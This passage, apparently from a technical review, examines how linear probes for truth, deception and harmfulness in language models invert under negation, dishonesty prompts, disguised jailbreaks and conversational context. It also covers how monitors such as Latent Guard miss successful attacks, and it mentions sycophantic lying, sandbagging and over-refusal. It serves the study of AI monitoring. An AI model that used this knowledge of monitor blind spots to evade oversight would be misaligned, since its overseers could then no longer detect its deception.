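Negated sentences are the best-studied case in which the arrangement of concepts matters. Suppose that, apart from noise and a constant, a truth probe gives each sentence the score

s = a·t + b·t·p

where t is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmed sentence and −1 for a negated one. The product t·p is +1 whenever the sentence would be true without its "not". "Paris is not in France" is false, for example, but it contains the true proposition that Paris is in France. The table shows the scores when a = 1 and b = 2.

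| Sentence | t | p | t·p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |

The score is (a + b)·t on affirmed sentences and (a − b)·t on negated ones. Training on affirmed sentences ensures that a + b is positive but does not constrain a − b. The probe inverts on negated sentences whenever b is greater than a. A test set that mixes the two kinds equally would partly hide the inversion. In the table, true sentences outrank false ones in three of the four pairs, so the overall AUROC is 0.75 even though the ranking of negated sentences is completely reversed.

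The sizes of a and b depend on the model's activations. Suppose the model adds t·g + t·p·q to each activation, where g is a vector for the truth of the whole sentence and q is a vector for the truth of the sentence without its "not". A difference-of-means probe fitted on affirmed sentences has w = 2(g + q). The corresponding difference for negated sentences is Δ′ = 2(g − q), so

w·Δ′ = 4(|g|² − |q|²)

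The probe therefore inverts exactly when q is longer than g, whatever the angle between them. If each class contains equal numbers of affirmed and negated sentences, the q terms cancel and w = 2g.

The empirical result came before this explanation. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier lie detector for LLaMA 30B, an open Meta model. Its probes were small neural networks, not linear probes, and were trained on true and false affirmed statements about several topics. They were 81% to 83% accurate on unfamiliar affirmed statements about science. On negated science statements, accuracy fell to 37% to 41%, depending on the layer, and on negated statements about companies it was 43% to 56%. About half the statements were true, so five of the six results on negated statements were below chance. This suggests, but cannot prove, that the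 probes ranked false statements above true ones.

When the training data also included negated statements about the other topic and the affirmed versions of the test statements, accuracy rose only to between 53% and 63%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in affirmed statements.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) suggests that that feature might be close association. Beijing and China are closely associated whether a sentence affirms or denies that one is in the other, so the feature would go with truth in "Beijing is in China" and with falsehood in "Beijing is not in China". The probability that a model assigns to a statement behaves similarly. For Llama 2 70B, its correlation with truth was 0.85 on statements about the locations of cities and −0.63 on their negations. Probes trained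 to tell likely from unlikely text, with no reference to truth, did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation was negative.

Marks and Tegmark also plotted the activations of true and false statements at different layers of Llama 2 13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were roughly perpendicular in later layers and aligned in still later ones. A probe trained on the city statements could therefore invert on their negations at one layer and transfer well at another. Model size had a similar effect. The directions from false to true for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were opposite in the 13B model but the same in the 70B model.

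The two-vector account comes from *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), which identified one direction that tracks truth in general and another whose relation to truth depends on whether the sentence is negated. According to a forum summary of the paper, the same pattern appeared in models from the Llama and Gemma families. A classifier that models both directions was 94% accurate on simple statements. On lies the model had told in more realistic scenarios, it was 95% accurate, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

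*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of the inversion, though only on a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. A direction fitted on affirmed statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on unseen affirmed facts and 0.079 on negated ones, where the general truth direction scored 0.954. The cosine between the true-minus-false differences for affirmed and negated statements was −0.415. If the two differences are about equally long, q is roughly 1.6 times as long as g, which fits the condition for inversion.

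Vicidomini also looked for the main direction of difference within pairs of true and false statements, mixing affirmed and negated pairs without labeling which were which. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.157 with the general one. In this model, a method that looks for the largest difference would therefore find the direction whose meaning reverses under negation.

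It's debatable whether q is polysemantic. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found three perpendicular directions in Llama 2, one for the truth of a sentence, one for the truth of its unnegated version and one for whether it contains a negation. If so, each direction carries a single concept, and the probe fitted on affirmed sentences carries two only because fitting blended them. Better training data can fix that, but it would probably help less in the early layers that Marks and Tegmark plotted, where the opposite orientations suggest that the model does not yet prominently represent the truth of the whole sentence.

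Negation does not always break a truth probe. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that negating statements had no effect on the AUROC of its linear or non-linear probes. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, propose that success depends more on the model than on the kind of probe, which would fit the changes with scale in Llama 2. The condition depends on the relative sizes of g and q, which need not be the same in every model.

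When the training data includes both polarities, the general direction can work well in a larger model. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one on Qwen3 32B using statements about cities and Spanish words, along with their negations, and reports an AUROC of 1.0 within each polarity. In 15 models, the same direction had an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00 on 200 held-out statements, but its median recall was only 50% at a 1% false positive rate.

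### Truth, sycophancy and pretended dishonesty

Negation is a narrow change of grammar. Ying and colleagues, whose similarity measure predicts how well probes transfer, also tested much broader changes in what makes a statement true or honest. They collected true and false statements of five types:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical
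- fictional, such as facts about Frodo
- ethical, which concerns whether an action is wrong

Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on two further datasets on sycophantic lying and what Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted lying.

Ying and colleagues built the sycophancy dataset by asking Llama 3.3 70B science questions without context, then repeating each question after an introduction from a supposed expert who favored a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they labelled the new answer a lie. This may be too strict, because deferring to a professor of physics is not necessarily lying. The model also switched more often when it had been less confident, as one would expect if some of the changes were sincere. They partly addressed this by keeping only confident answers in one version and only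 answers that were originally correct in another, and the results were similar. The near-chance transfer could still mean that the model did not represent some of its revised answers as false.

The model's own training also affected these results. On sycophancy, probes for four of the truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.74 (base) to 0.59 (chat).

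The one probe that clearly inverted, with an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truth, was trained on the expectation-inverted dataset. In this dataset, the model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. True statements then go against what the user expects, so Ying and colleagues label them as lies and label false statements as honest. A perfect detector of literal truth would have an AUROC of 0 on these labels, so it's unsurprising that a probe trained on them tends to score false statements above true ones elsewhere.

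The formula for negation also applies here if p is +1 in an ordinary conversation and −1 under the dishonesty prompt. The honesty label is then t·p instead of t. A probe that works in both settings needs a positive slope on truth in ordinary conversation and a negative slope under the dishonesty prompt, so b must be greater than a.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it performed well on each of them. They conclude that a general truth direction exists despite the poor transfer between pairs of datasets. But the labels are reversed under the dishonesty prompt, so the joint probe must score false statements above true ones there. It may be a good detector of whether a statement meets expectations, but it would be inverted as a detector of literal falsehoods in that setting.

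The transfer was also asymmetric. Ordinary truth probes scored about 0.55 on the expectation-inverted data, close to chance, while probes trained on the expectation-inverted data scored well below chance on the ordinary data. Difference-of-means probes with roughly bell-shaped scores could not produce this asymmetry, because w·Δ′ would be the same in both directions. Ying and colleagues used logistic regression, whose weights also depend on the noise in each training set.

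They then used erasure to count the model's truth directions. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain, and the next four also did well across domains. After removing these five and some directions shared by smaller groups of domains, they could still train accurate probes for individual domains, but most of those probes were near chance on the other domains.

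In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues erased all the linearly readable information about one type of truth and retrained probes on the others. Each new probe still worked on its own type, but it transferred to some domains and failed on others. They conclude that truth directions vary in generality, with many shared by some domains but not all. They acknowledge that a language model wrote most of the statements and may have introduced spurious features. A direction that works in only one domain could therefore reflect a quirk of its dataset instead of a separate notion of truth.

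### Categories of harm

Harm could have a similar structure, since a request for weapons and a racist joke have little in common besides being harmful. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 harm categories on Llama 3.1 8B, using ten harmful prompts from the category and ten harmless ones from Alpaca. On held-out data, the probes' average accuracy was 0.90 on the output of the model's attention step and 0.89 on its main activations. The paper then tested the probes on prompts from new sources, 100 from HarmBench and 100 school mathematics problems, using the highest of the 55 probe scores for each prompt. Average accuracy fell to 0.65 on the attention output and 0.60 on the main activations.

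This is weak transfer. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, an accuracy of 0.65 means that recall was 30 percentage points higher than the false positive rate, and 0.60 means 20 points higher. The probes' main error was classifying harmful prompts as safe, especially in the earliest and latest layers. This happened much more often on a second model, Qwen2 7B. The averages give no reason to suspect an inversion, but we can't rule one out at some layer without the rankings at each layer.

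Shah and colleagues also found that the 55 directions were almost parallel. In nearly every layer, a single direction accounted for 95% of their combined squared length. This could reflect a general harm direction, or it could come from the Alpaca prompts that all the probes used as harmless examples, since anything that sets Alpaca apart would push every probe the same way. The highest-scoring words support the second explanation, because the probes for weapons and data theft both responded strongly to "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the". When the researchers removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on the remaining activations, the new probe was still highly accurate, so one direction did not contain everything that distinguished the harmful prompts from the Alpaca prompts.

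In an exploratory forum report, Maruyama and Pace tracked seven harm categories through 39 training stages of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. For each category, they subtracted the average activation of harmless Alpaca prompts from that of harmful BeaverTails prompts. The resulting directions shared a component at every stage but never merged. The direction for violence stayed close to a general harm direction, while the one for privacy violations stayed much further from it.

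Much of this structure was already present at the first checkpoint, before the model could have learned what harm is. The directions had an AUROC of about 0.9 or more on familiar data at that point. These early scores dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8 when a language model reworded the test prompts. They were about 0.5 to 0.7 when the directions had to separate harmful prompts from the harmless rewrites that Wang and colleagues had made in the same sentence frames. Scores on both tests had risen by the end of training. Maruyama and Pace report no inversion, only near-chance transfer early in training.

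Neither study closely matches the negation experiments. A close match would have to vary a second property that might reverse the meaning of a harm feature. For instance, a feature for dangerous acts might respond to a request for help poisoning someone, and even more strongly to a request for help preventing a poisoning. The different harm categories show that harm has several components, but not that any of them changes sign.

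### Whether a general direction was there to find

Ying and colleagues argue that poor transfer does not prove that a model has no general direction, since the probe may have failed to find it. The evidence on truth directions supports them. Adding negated sentences to the training data can recover a direction that works on both affirmative and negated sentences, and training jointly on very different datasets can recover one that fits their labels. But both methods use labelled examples of the kind of data on which the original probe failed, so a developer who has not yet seen the target data needs another way to find the general direction.

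Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained logistic regression probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations. They used the role-play dataset from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues for training and the insider-trading and sandbagging datasets for testing. To limit what a probe could use, they took the 100 principal components along which the role-play activations varied most and looked for subsets that transferred well. They always fitted the probe's weights on the role-play data.

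One method chose components by greedy search, repeatedly adding whichever one most improved the AUROC on labelled target data. Another method used no target data. Instead, a language model read the role-play examples at the two ends of each component, described how they differed and rated how useful that difference would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received 6 out of 10, the highest rating given, in both runs.

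| Components available to the probe | Target labels needed | AUROC, insider-trading report | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | No | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by a language model | No | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen by greedy search | Yes | 0.929 | 0.832 |

On a third dataset, in which the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, the unrestricted probe already scored 0.874, so it had little room to improve.

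The greedy search nearly matched probes trained directly on the target data, using an average of only 8 to 15 components. Yoo and Skapars take this as evidence that a transferable subspace exists. The result is weaker evidence for a general deception direction, because the search tends to select components that have the same sign in both datasets. About half of the 100 components would match by chance even if the signs in the two datasets were unrelated. Yoo and Skapars tested each subset on target examples that the search had not used, but these came from the same dataset, so chance matches would hold for them too.

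The components it selected also overlapped very little. The published lists for the three targets contain 13, 7 and 15 components, and none appears on all three. Five appear on two lists, compared with an average of about four for random lists of the same lengths. A general direction could still be spread across so many components that different subsets capture it equally well, but the lists provide little support for one.

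Yoo and Skapars did find an inversion in another test. They picked the components with the largest absolute weights in a probe trained on the sandbagging data, then fitted a new probe to those components using role-play data. The new probe's AUROC on sandbagging was below chance. Some of the components that best separated honest from deceptive sandbagging responses must therefore have had the opposite relationship to deception in the role-play data. This could be because the model uses those components for several concepts, or because the datasets have different confounds.

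The unrestricted probe's score of 0.606 on sandbagging is hard to reconcile with the August 2026 experiment, in which role-play probes inverted on the same kind of data in all five models. The two experiments processed the activations and fitted the probes differently, and may have differed in other ways. Whether role-play probes invert on sandbagging data evidently depends on more than the choice of datasets.

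The results with the components chosen by the language model are the best evidence that developers can find a more general direction in advance. The improvement on the insider-trading reports was large, and the 19 components with the most variance did much worse. But the gain on sandbagging was small, the study covered only one model and one training set, and it did not compare the selection with random sets of 19 components.

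A direction that passes every available test could still reverse on a new kind of data. In the comments on the forum summary of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether the general truth direction might itself be a combination of features that happens to work on the sentences tested so far but could fail on, for example, French text. The paper's author replied that this was impossible to rule out, although the direction had worked on new topics, new types of statement and realistic lies.

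The score may also depend on how truth interacts with language, which adds a third term, c·t·r, where r is +1 for English and −1 for French. Training on affirmed and negated English sentences can bring b close to zero, but the slope on truth is then a + c in English and a − c in French. If c is greater than a, the probe inverts on French, and no English test set would reveal it.

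## Harmfulness, refusal and attack success as different targets

A probe's ranking can also reverse when the data stays the same and only the target label changes. Developers may want a "harm score" to predict whether a request is harmful, whether the model will refuse it, or whether a harmful answer will result. These three labels often disagree, as in these invented cases.

| Case | Harmful request | Refusal | Harmful answer |
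|---|---|---|---|
| The model declines to write a phishing email | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model writes the phishing email | Yes | No | Yes |
| Asked for a phishing email, the model gives tips on spotting one | Yes | No | No |
| The model declines to explain how to kill a Python process | No | Yes | No |
| The model gives a cake recipe | No | No | No |

The fourth case is an over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one.

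Ordinary tests hardly distinguish harmfulness from refusal. On held-out prompts from familiar collections, the 15 chat models in the study by Mishra and colleagues typically refused 94% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Scoring each prompt 1 if the model refused and 0 if it answered would therefore predict harmfulness with an AUROC of about 0.965. But the same models typically refused only 5% of harmful requests that came with a persuasive justification, so the harmfulness and refusal labels nearly always differed on those prompts.

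### Two token positions

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares a chat model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last formatting token, just before the reply. The model has processed the whole request at both positions.

One experiment compared the activations of mismatched requests, meaning harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused, with two averages. One average was over harmful requests that the model refused, and the other was over harmless requests that it answered. At the last instruction token, the accepted harmful requests tended to be close to the refused harmful ones, and the refused harmless requests were close to the answered harmless ones, so the activations grouped by harmfulness. At the last formatting token, they grouped by whether the model refused.

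A probe's sign can therefore depend on which token it uses. Suppose a probe scores activations at the last formatting token by their closeness to the average for refused harmful requests. Over-refused harmless requests will tend to score high, and accepted harmful requests will tend to score low. On a test set of these two groups, the probe would invert as a detector of harmfulness, though it would still be a good detector of refusal.

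The evidence from the clusters has two weaknesses. In a forum post also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers concede that the last formatting token might still encode harmfulness. The model may also have misclassified the requests that it wrongly accepted or refused, in which case its classification would match its behaviour.

The second weakness is how they identified accepted requests. For the comparison at the last instruction token, they ran the models without the formatting tokens, which greatly reduced refusals. Mishra and colleagues repeated this on 18 models and found that the replies mostly became incoherent rather than compliant, so many of the requests counted as accepted may not have been. For Llama 3 8B, the number of harmful requests counted as accepted rose from 39 to 226, but the share of these that the model had actually complied with fell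 from 88% to 10%.

### A question that reverses the expected reply

Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They computed a harmfulness direction as a difference of means at the last instruction token and compared it with a refusal direction. The cosine between the two was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, according to their conference slides. Yet adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the directions did different things.

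To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The correct answer is then an agreeable word for a harmful request and a word that resembles a refusal for a harmless one. The slides give two examples.

| Request | Change to the activations | Reply |
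|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Add refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Add refusal direction | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the verdict as expected on both requests. It can't simply be a push towards refusal words, because here it produced "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction led to "No" for both requests, so the model declared a bomb harmless. Anyone who mistook the refusal direction for a harm direction would conclude that it had the wrong sign.

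It is less clear what the refusal direction represents. A commenter on the forum post objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a true refusal would decline to answer it. One of the researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. They also expected the model to sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No" if it weren't told to choose between two words. The experiment is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but it doesn't show that the refusal direction represents a decision to decline.

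### Harmless requests that models refuse

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, which makes refusal a poor proxy for harm on those requests. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied this over-refusal in Llama 3.1 8B on legitimate tasks with alarming content, such as analysing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" They computed one direction from answered harmless requests to refused harmful ones, and another from answered harmless requests to refused harmless ones.

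The cosine between these directions levelled off at about 0.41. Because it is positive, a probe on the first direction gives over-refused requests a higher average score than other harmless requests, which leads to false alarms. But the overlap is partial, and the over-refusal direction varied from task to task. When Maskey and colleagues removed the first direction from the activations, refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%, while over-refusals fell by less.

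These results don't fully match the clusters Zhao and colleagues found. Maskey and colleagues also used the final token, but their over-refused requests were grouped with other requests for the same task rather than with refused harmful ones. Translation and sentiment analysis have very different templates, so the task may account for most of the variation in the activations and hide a smaller shift towards refusal. The positive cosine is consistent with such a shift.

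### Latent Guard and the model's own refusals

If a model's activations represent a request as harmful even when the model answers it, a monitor could use those activations to catch the mistake. Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard is based on this idea. At every layer, it measures the cosine similarity between the last instruction token's activation and the average activation for harmful requests, then subtracts the similarity to the average for harmless requests. It flags the request if the mean of these differences across layers is at least zero.

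Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text. On persuasive prompts that had succeeded against Qwen2, Latent Guard was 75% accurate and Llama Guard 17.8%. They also report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely affected its internal representation of harmfulness.

The persuasive prompts were all harmful, so these figures don't show how many harmless prompts in similar language each detector would flag. In October 2026, Mishra and colleagues tested this on their 2,248 reworded requests. They treated each model's refusals as a detector. These refusals typically flagged 32.1% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, they set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless requests as the model had refused.

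| Detector | Harmful requests caught (median) | Models where it clearly beat refusal | Models where it clearly did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% | – | – |
| Latent Guard, last instruction token | 22.5% | 0 | 13 |
| Linear probe, last instruction token, 2,000 examples per class | 31.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Latent Guard, last formatting token | 43.9% | 12 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% | 9 | 2 |

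As published, Latent Guard caught fewer harmful requests than counting the model's refusals would have. Moving it to the last formatting token made it better than counting refusals, with no other change to the method or its 200 training prompts.

This improvement probably doesn't come from a better judgement of harm. Mishra and colleagues tested whether a score follows the decisions of the particular model it reads. For two models A and B, they took only the requests that one refused and the other answered. They calculated the AUROC of A's score for A's refusals and of B's score for B's refusals, added the two and subtracted 1. Suppose both scores were the same function of the text, with an AUROC of 0.7 for A's refusals. The AUROC for B's refusals would be 0.3, because B refused exactly the requests that A answered, and the result would be 0. A positive result means each score tends to follow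 its own model's decisions.

On a separate set of 1,048 natural prompts, the median result for Latent Guard was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last formatting token, compared with 0.45 for the probability that the model's reply would begin with a typical refusal word. The score at the last instruction token is therefore only weakly related to the individual model's decision, whereas the later score depends on it substantially. This dependence is a weakness when a model declines a harmless request. Qwen3 8B, asked for a three-step plan to "assassinate procrastination", declined before offering a plan to overcome procrastination, and Latent Guard flagged the request only at the last formatting token.

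The same pattern held across all 38 combinations of method, token and training data in the study. Every combination that clearly beat the models' refusals also followed the models' decisions. A plain refusal direction, computed much as Arditi and colleagues did, caught as many harmful requests as Latent Guard at the last formatting token. A monitor that follows the model's decisions can catch near-refusals, but it is a poor check on a model that is fully willing to help with a harmful request.

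Much of the gain may also come from how the study counted refusals. It searched replies for stock phrases such as apologies, so refusals worded differently counted as answers. At the median rates, Latent Guard at the last formatting token missed 6% of the harmful requests that counted as refused, which lowers its hit rate relative to the refusals' by 0.32 × 0.06, or about 2 percentage points. It caught 18% of those that counted as answered, which adds 0.68 × 0.18, or about 12 points. But of 135 replies that counted as answers to harmful requests, a language model classified only 13 as giving harmful help. Better labels would raise the refusals' hit rate, making the published version of Latent Guard look even worse by comparison.

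The threshold explains much of the apparent conflict with the original results. When Mishra and colleagues set it using ordinary harmless prompts, their linear probe flagged 72% of the persuasive requests that the models had answered, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the signal persists under such attacks. But the probe also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded requests, while the models refused 4.5% of them.

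Llama Guard's poor result on persuasive prompts seems to be a threshold failure too. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, it flagged only 11% of the persuasive versions of requests it had flagged in plain form, yet its AUROC fell by at most 0.03. It ranked the reworded requests better than Latent Guard did on all 15 models, by a median of 0.186 AUROC.

### Successful attacks below failed ones

None of the detectors in that comparison inverted for harmfulness. The clearest reversal appears when researchers use a harm score to predict which attacks will succeed. Luo and colleagues tested this with their attention-based detector, trained on BeaverTails. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a benchmark for attacks on chat models, and prepared a plain and a disguised version of each. Llama 3.1 8B answered every version, and Llama Guard 3 judged whether each answer was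 harmful.

Disguising the harmful requests raised the number that succeeded from 5 to 27. The detector's AUROC for harmfulness fell from 0.936 to 0.803, still well above chance. But among the 100 disguised harmful requests, the detector tended to score the 27 successes below the 73 failures. Its AUROC for success was 0.220 (95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.343).

A filter based on the score would therefore mostly block attacks that were going to fail anyway. Luo and colleagues set thresholds for false positive rates of about 5% and 10% on harmless BeaverTails prompts.

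| False positive rate | Failed attacks blocked | Successful attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 42.5% (31 of 73) | 14.8% (4 of 27) |
| 11.1% | 80.8% (59 of 73) | 29.6% (8 of 27) |

The stricter filter blocked 35 out of 100 harmful requests but prevented only four harmful answers, so an operator who looked only at harmful requests would overestimate how much harm it prevented. A looser threshold blocked more of both groups but widened the gap between them.

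At the 5.7% rate, the filter still blocked about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as randomly blocking 5.7% of requests would have. According to Luo and colleagues, it would have missed 53% of the successful attacks that got through even without a disguise. They attribute another 23% to the general fall in scores under disguise and 24% to the reversed ranking. At the higher false positive rate, the reversal's share was 53%.

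### Why the requests that succeed score lower

There is a simple explanation for the reversal:

1. The harm score roughly follows how harmful a request appears to the model.
2. The model tends to refuse requests that appear more harmful.
3. A harmful request can succeed only if the model doesn't refuse it.
4. The harmful requests that succeed are therefore mostly those that appear less harmful, and they get lower scores.

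Suppose five harmful requests have apparent harm levels of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, all harmless requests are below 2, and the model refuses anything above 3.5. A score that measures apparent harm perfectly has an AUROC of 1 for harmfulness. Among the harmful requests, only those at 2 and 3 succeed, so the score's AUROC for success is 0. In practice, the score is imperfect and other factors also affect refusal, so a less extreme figure such as 0.220 is unsurprising.

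If this is right, the reversal should also appear on plain, undisguised requests, and it does. The detector ranked the harmfulness of these requests very well, but its AUROC for attack success among the harmful ones was 0.128. Changing the target from harmfulness to attack success was therefore enough to reverse the ranking on the same prompts. Only five attacks succeeded, so the exact figure is very uncertain, but its confidence interval of 0.025 to 0.259 is entirely below chance.

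Mishra and colleagues' results on natural prompts also fit the argument. Among harmful prompts, Latent Guard at the last instruction token had a median AUROC of 0.71 for predicting refusal, so its AUROC for predicting an answer was 0.29. At the last formatting token, its AUROC for predicting an answer was 0.10. These figures come from 15 models and a different kind of detector, but they are not quite the same measurement because many of the "answers" contained no harmful help.

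The first step of the argument may be stronger than necessary to explain the reversal. Even a word classifier tended to score refused harmful prompts above answered ones, with an AUROC of 0.62. Blatant wording could raise a detector's score and separately make a model more likely to refuse. Mishra and colleagues credit a similar account to Karne (2026), who found that safety monitors flag refused requests more often than answered ones and attributed this to explicitness.

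Differences between the underlying requests, however, do not fully explain the link between detector score and attack success. Luo and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounted for the type of disguise, the plain version's score and whether the plain version had succeeded, and a higher score on the disguised version still predicted a lower chance of success. They hypothesize that a disguise may weaken the features the detector relies on and separately change whatever governs compliance.

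The explanation can be consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that accepted harmful requests are close to refused harmful ones at the last instruction token. They tested only whether each request was closer to the refused harmful average or the harmless average, so a request could be classed as harmful and still appear less harmful than others that the model refuses. In the example above, the successful requests at 2 and 3 could still be nearer to the refused harmful average if most harmless requests had large negative scores.

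Jailbreaks may also vary in what they suppress. Zhao and colleagues report in a forum post that jailbreaks generally reduced the refusal signal but that the harmfulness signal remained strong for some of them. The abstract of *HARC* (2026) instead describes attacks as suppressing both directions before the reply begins. A harmfulness score should be able to catch an attack that lowers only the refusal signal. The sign reversal should be strongest where an attack's success depends on making the request appear less harmful.

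### Other attacks, models and judges

The reversal on Llama also appears in four other internal scores that Luo and colleagues tried, with AUROCs for attack success between 0.145 and 0.248 on the disguised requests. One of these scores compared the model's tendency to begin its reply with refusing words and with agreeing words. A good predictor of refusal should have a low AUROC for attack success, because a refused request does not produce a harmful answer. The result is a failure only if someone uses the score to predict attack success.

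Llama Guard's verdicts on the prompts had an AUROC of 0.507, so they didn't show the reversal, probably because they hardly varied. A yes-or-no verdict that flagged all 27 successes and 72 of the 73 failures would have the same rounded AUROC, since nearly every pairing of a success with a failure would be a tie. On 350 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, where 133 attacks succeeded, Llama Guard had an AUROC of 0.625 and the attention-based detector had 0.359.

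Mistral 7B is the main exception. It gave harmful answers to 68 of the 100 plain harmful requests and 70 of the disguised ones, and Llama's score had an AUROC of 0.491 for success. A score computed from Mistral's own attention did no better, at 0.470. This broadly fits the simple explanation, because apparent harm has less influence on which requests succeed when a model refuses little. Qwen2.5 7B did show a reversal, with an AUROC of 0.163 using Llama's score, but only ten disguised requests succeeded.

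The researchers also tested seven established attack methods on Llama, each with two judges. Six of the 14 AUROCs were clearly below chance, and the other eight were compatible with no relationship. When the researchers pooled these results with those from nine combinations of score and model, the AUROC was 0.313 (confidence interval 0.212 to 0.422). The 23 tests shared many requests, so they provide much less evidence than 23 independent experiments would.

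Automated judges produced all of the success labels. A second judge, Qwen3 14B, labeled only 14 of the 100 disguised requests on Llama as successes, all of them among the 27 that Llama Guard had labeled as successes. The AUROC was still 0.220, so one judge's errors are unlikely to have produced the reversal. But the judges' labels often differed, and no human checked them. A third judge labeled about 30% of outright refusals as successes, so Luo and colleagues excluded it from their conclusions.

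### Training on outcomes

Reversing the harm score's sign would raise its AUROC for success on the disguised harmful requests to 0.780, but would lower its AUROC for harmfulness to 0.197. A better approach is to train on the outcome the operator wants to predict. Luo and colleagues trained a second classifier on the same attention measurements, using success or failure as the label. They kept all versions of each request together in either the training or the test data. On the disguised harmful requests, the new classifier had an AUROC of 0.930, so the measurements did contain information about success, but the original detector had combined them to predict a different label.

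The classifier also worked on a type of disguise absent from its training data, with an AUROC of 0.875. When researchers trained the same approach on outcomes from WildJailbreak, it reached 0.725 on that collection's prompts, only modestly better than a word classifier at 0.651. The outcome labels depend on the attacked model and the judge as well as the request, so a developer would need new labels after changing the model. Probes trained on outcomes can also invert. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work on Llama 3.1 8B by Kirch and colleagues (2025), in which probes trained to predict success on some families of attack could fall below chance on others.

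## When a representation reverses during a conversation

A probe's scores can change sign during a conversation even when the model, the probe and the question stay the same. Suppose a factuality probe scores both possible answers to "Do you experience qualia?", where qualia are subjective conscious experiences. At the start of a chat, "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2. Later in the same chat, "No" scores −1 and "Yes" scores 2. The activations for both answers have crossed the probe's decision boundary because each token's vector also depends on the text before it.

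In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind found reversals of this kind. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and tested probes for factuality and ethics, not harm.

### Scoring both answers

The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions about basic science, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and about the model's own identity. It then rewrote each question so that the opposite answer was correct. "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often, so a probe could not succeed by telling the two words apart.

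The researchers gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as if Gemma had replied that way. They took the activation at the answer token, so the probe could also score answers that Gemma would not have chosen. They trained the probe, a regularized logistic regression, to separate factual from non-factual answers on 90% of the questions and kept the other 10% for testing.

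They summarized the results with a margin score:

margin = Σ [ φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻) ]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, a⁻ is the non-factual answer, and the sum runs over all the questions. If "No" is the factual answer to the qualia question above, that question adds 5 to the margin at the start of the chat and −3 later.

The margin equals the number of questions times w·Δ′, with factual answers in place of harmful items, so a negative margin usually means an inversion. The margin doesn't show how many questions reversed, because a few large reversals can outweigh many small gaps in the right direction.

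### Opposite day

In the first test, a short scripted chat, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two example questions followed with inverted answers, including a claim that the Earth is larger than the sun. Before the chat, the probe cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to the held-out science questions. The separation shrank after the announcement and reversed after the examples. An ethics direction, which the researchers fitted on yes/no questions, reversed too. Both directions also flipped in Qwen3 14B, though the results were noisier.

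Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the probe may have learned which answer the model treats as the right one to give, rather than which answer it holds true. Chat training encourages factual answers, so ordinary prompts cannot separate the two properties. This explanation avoids the strange conclusion that a three-turn game changed what the model holds true about the sun.

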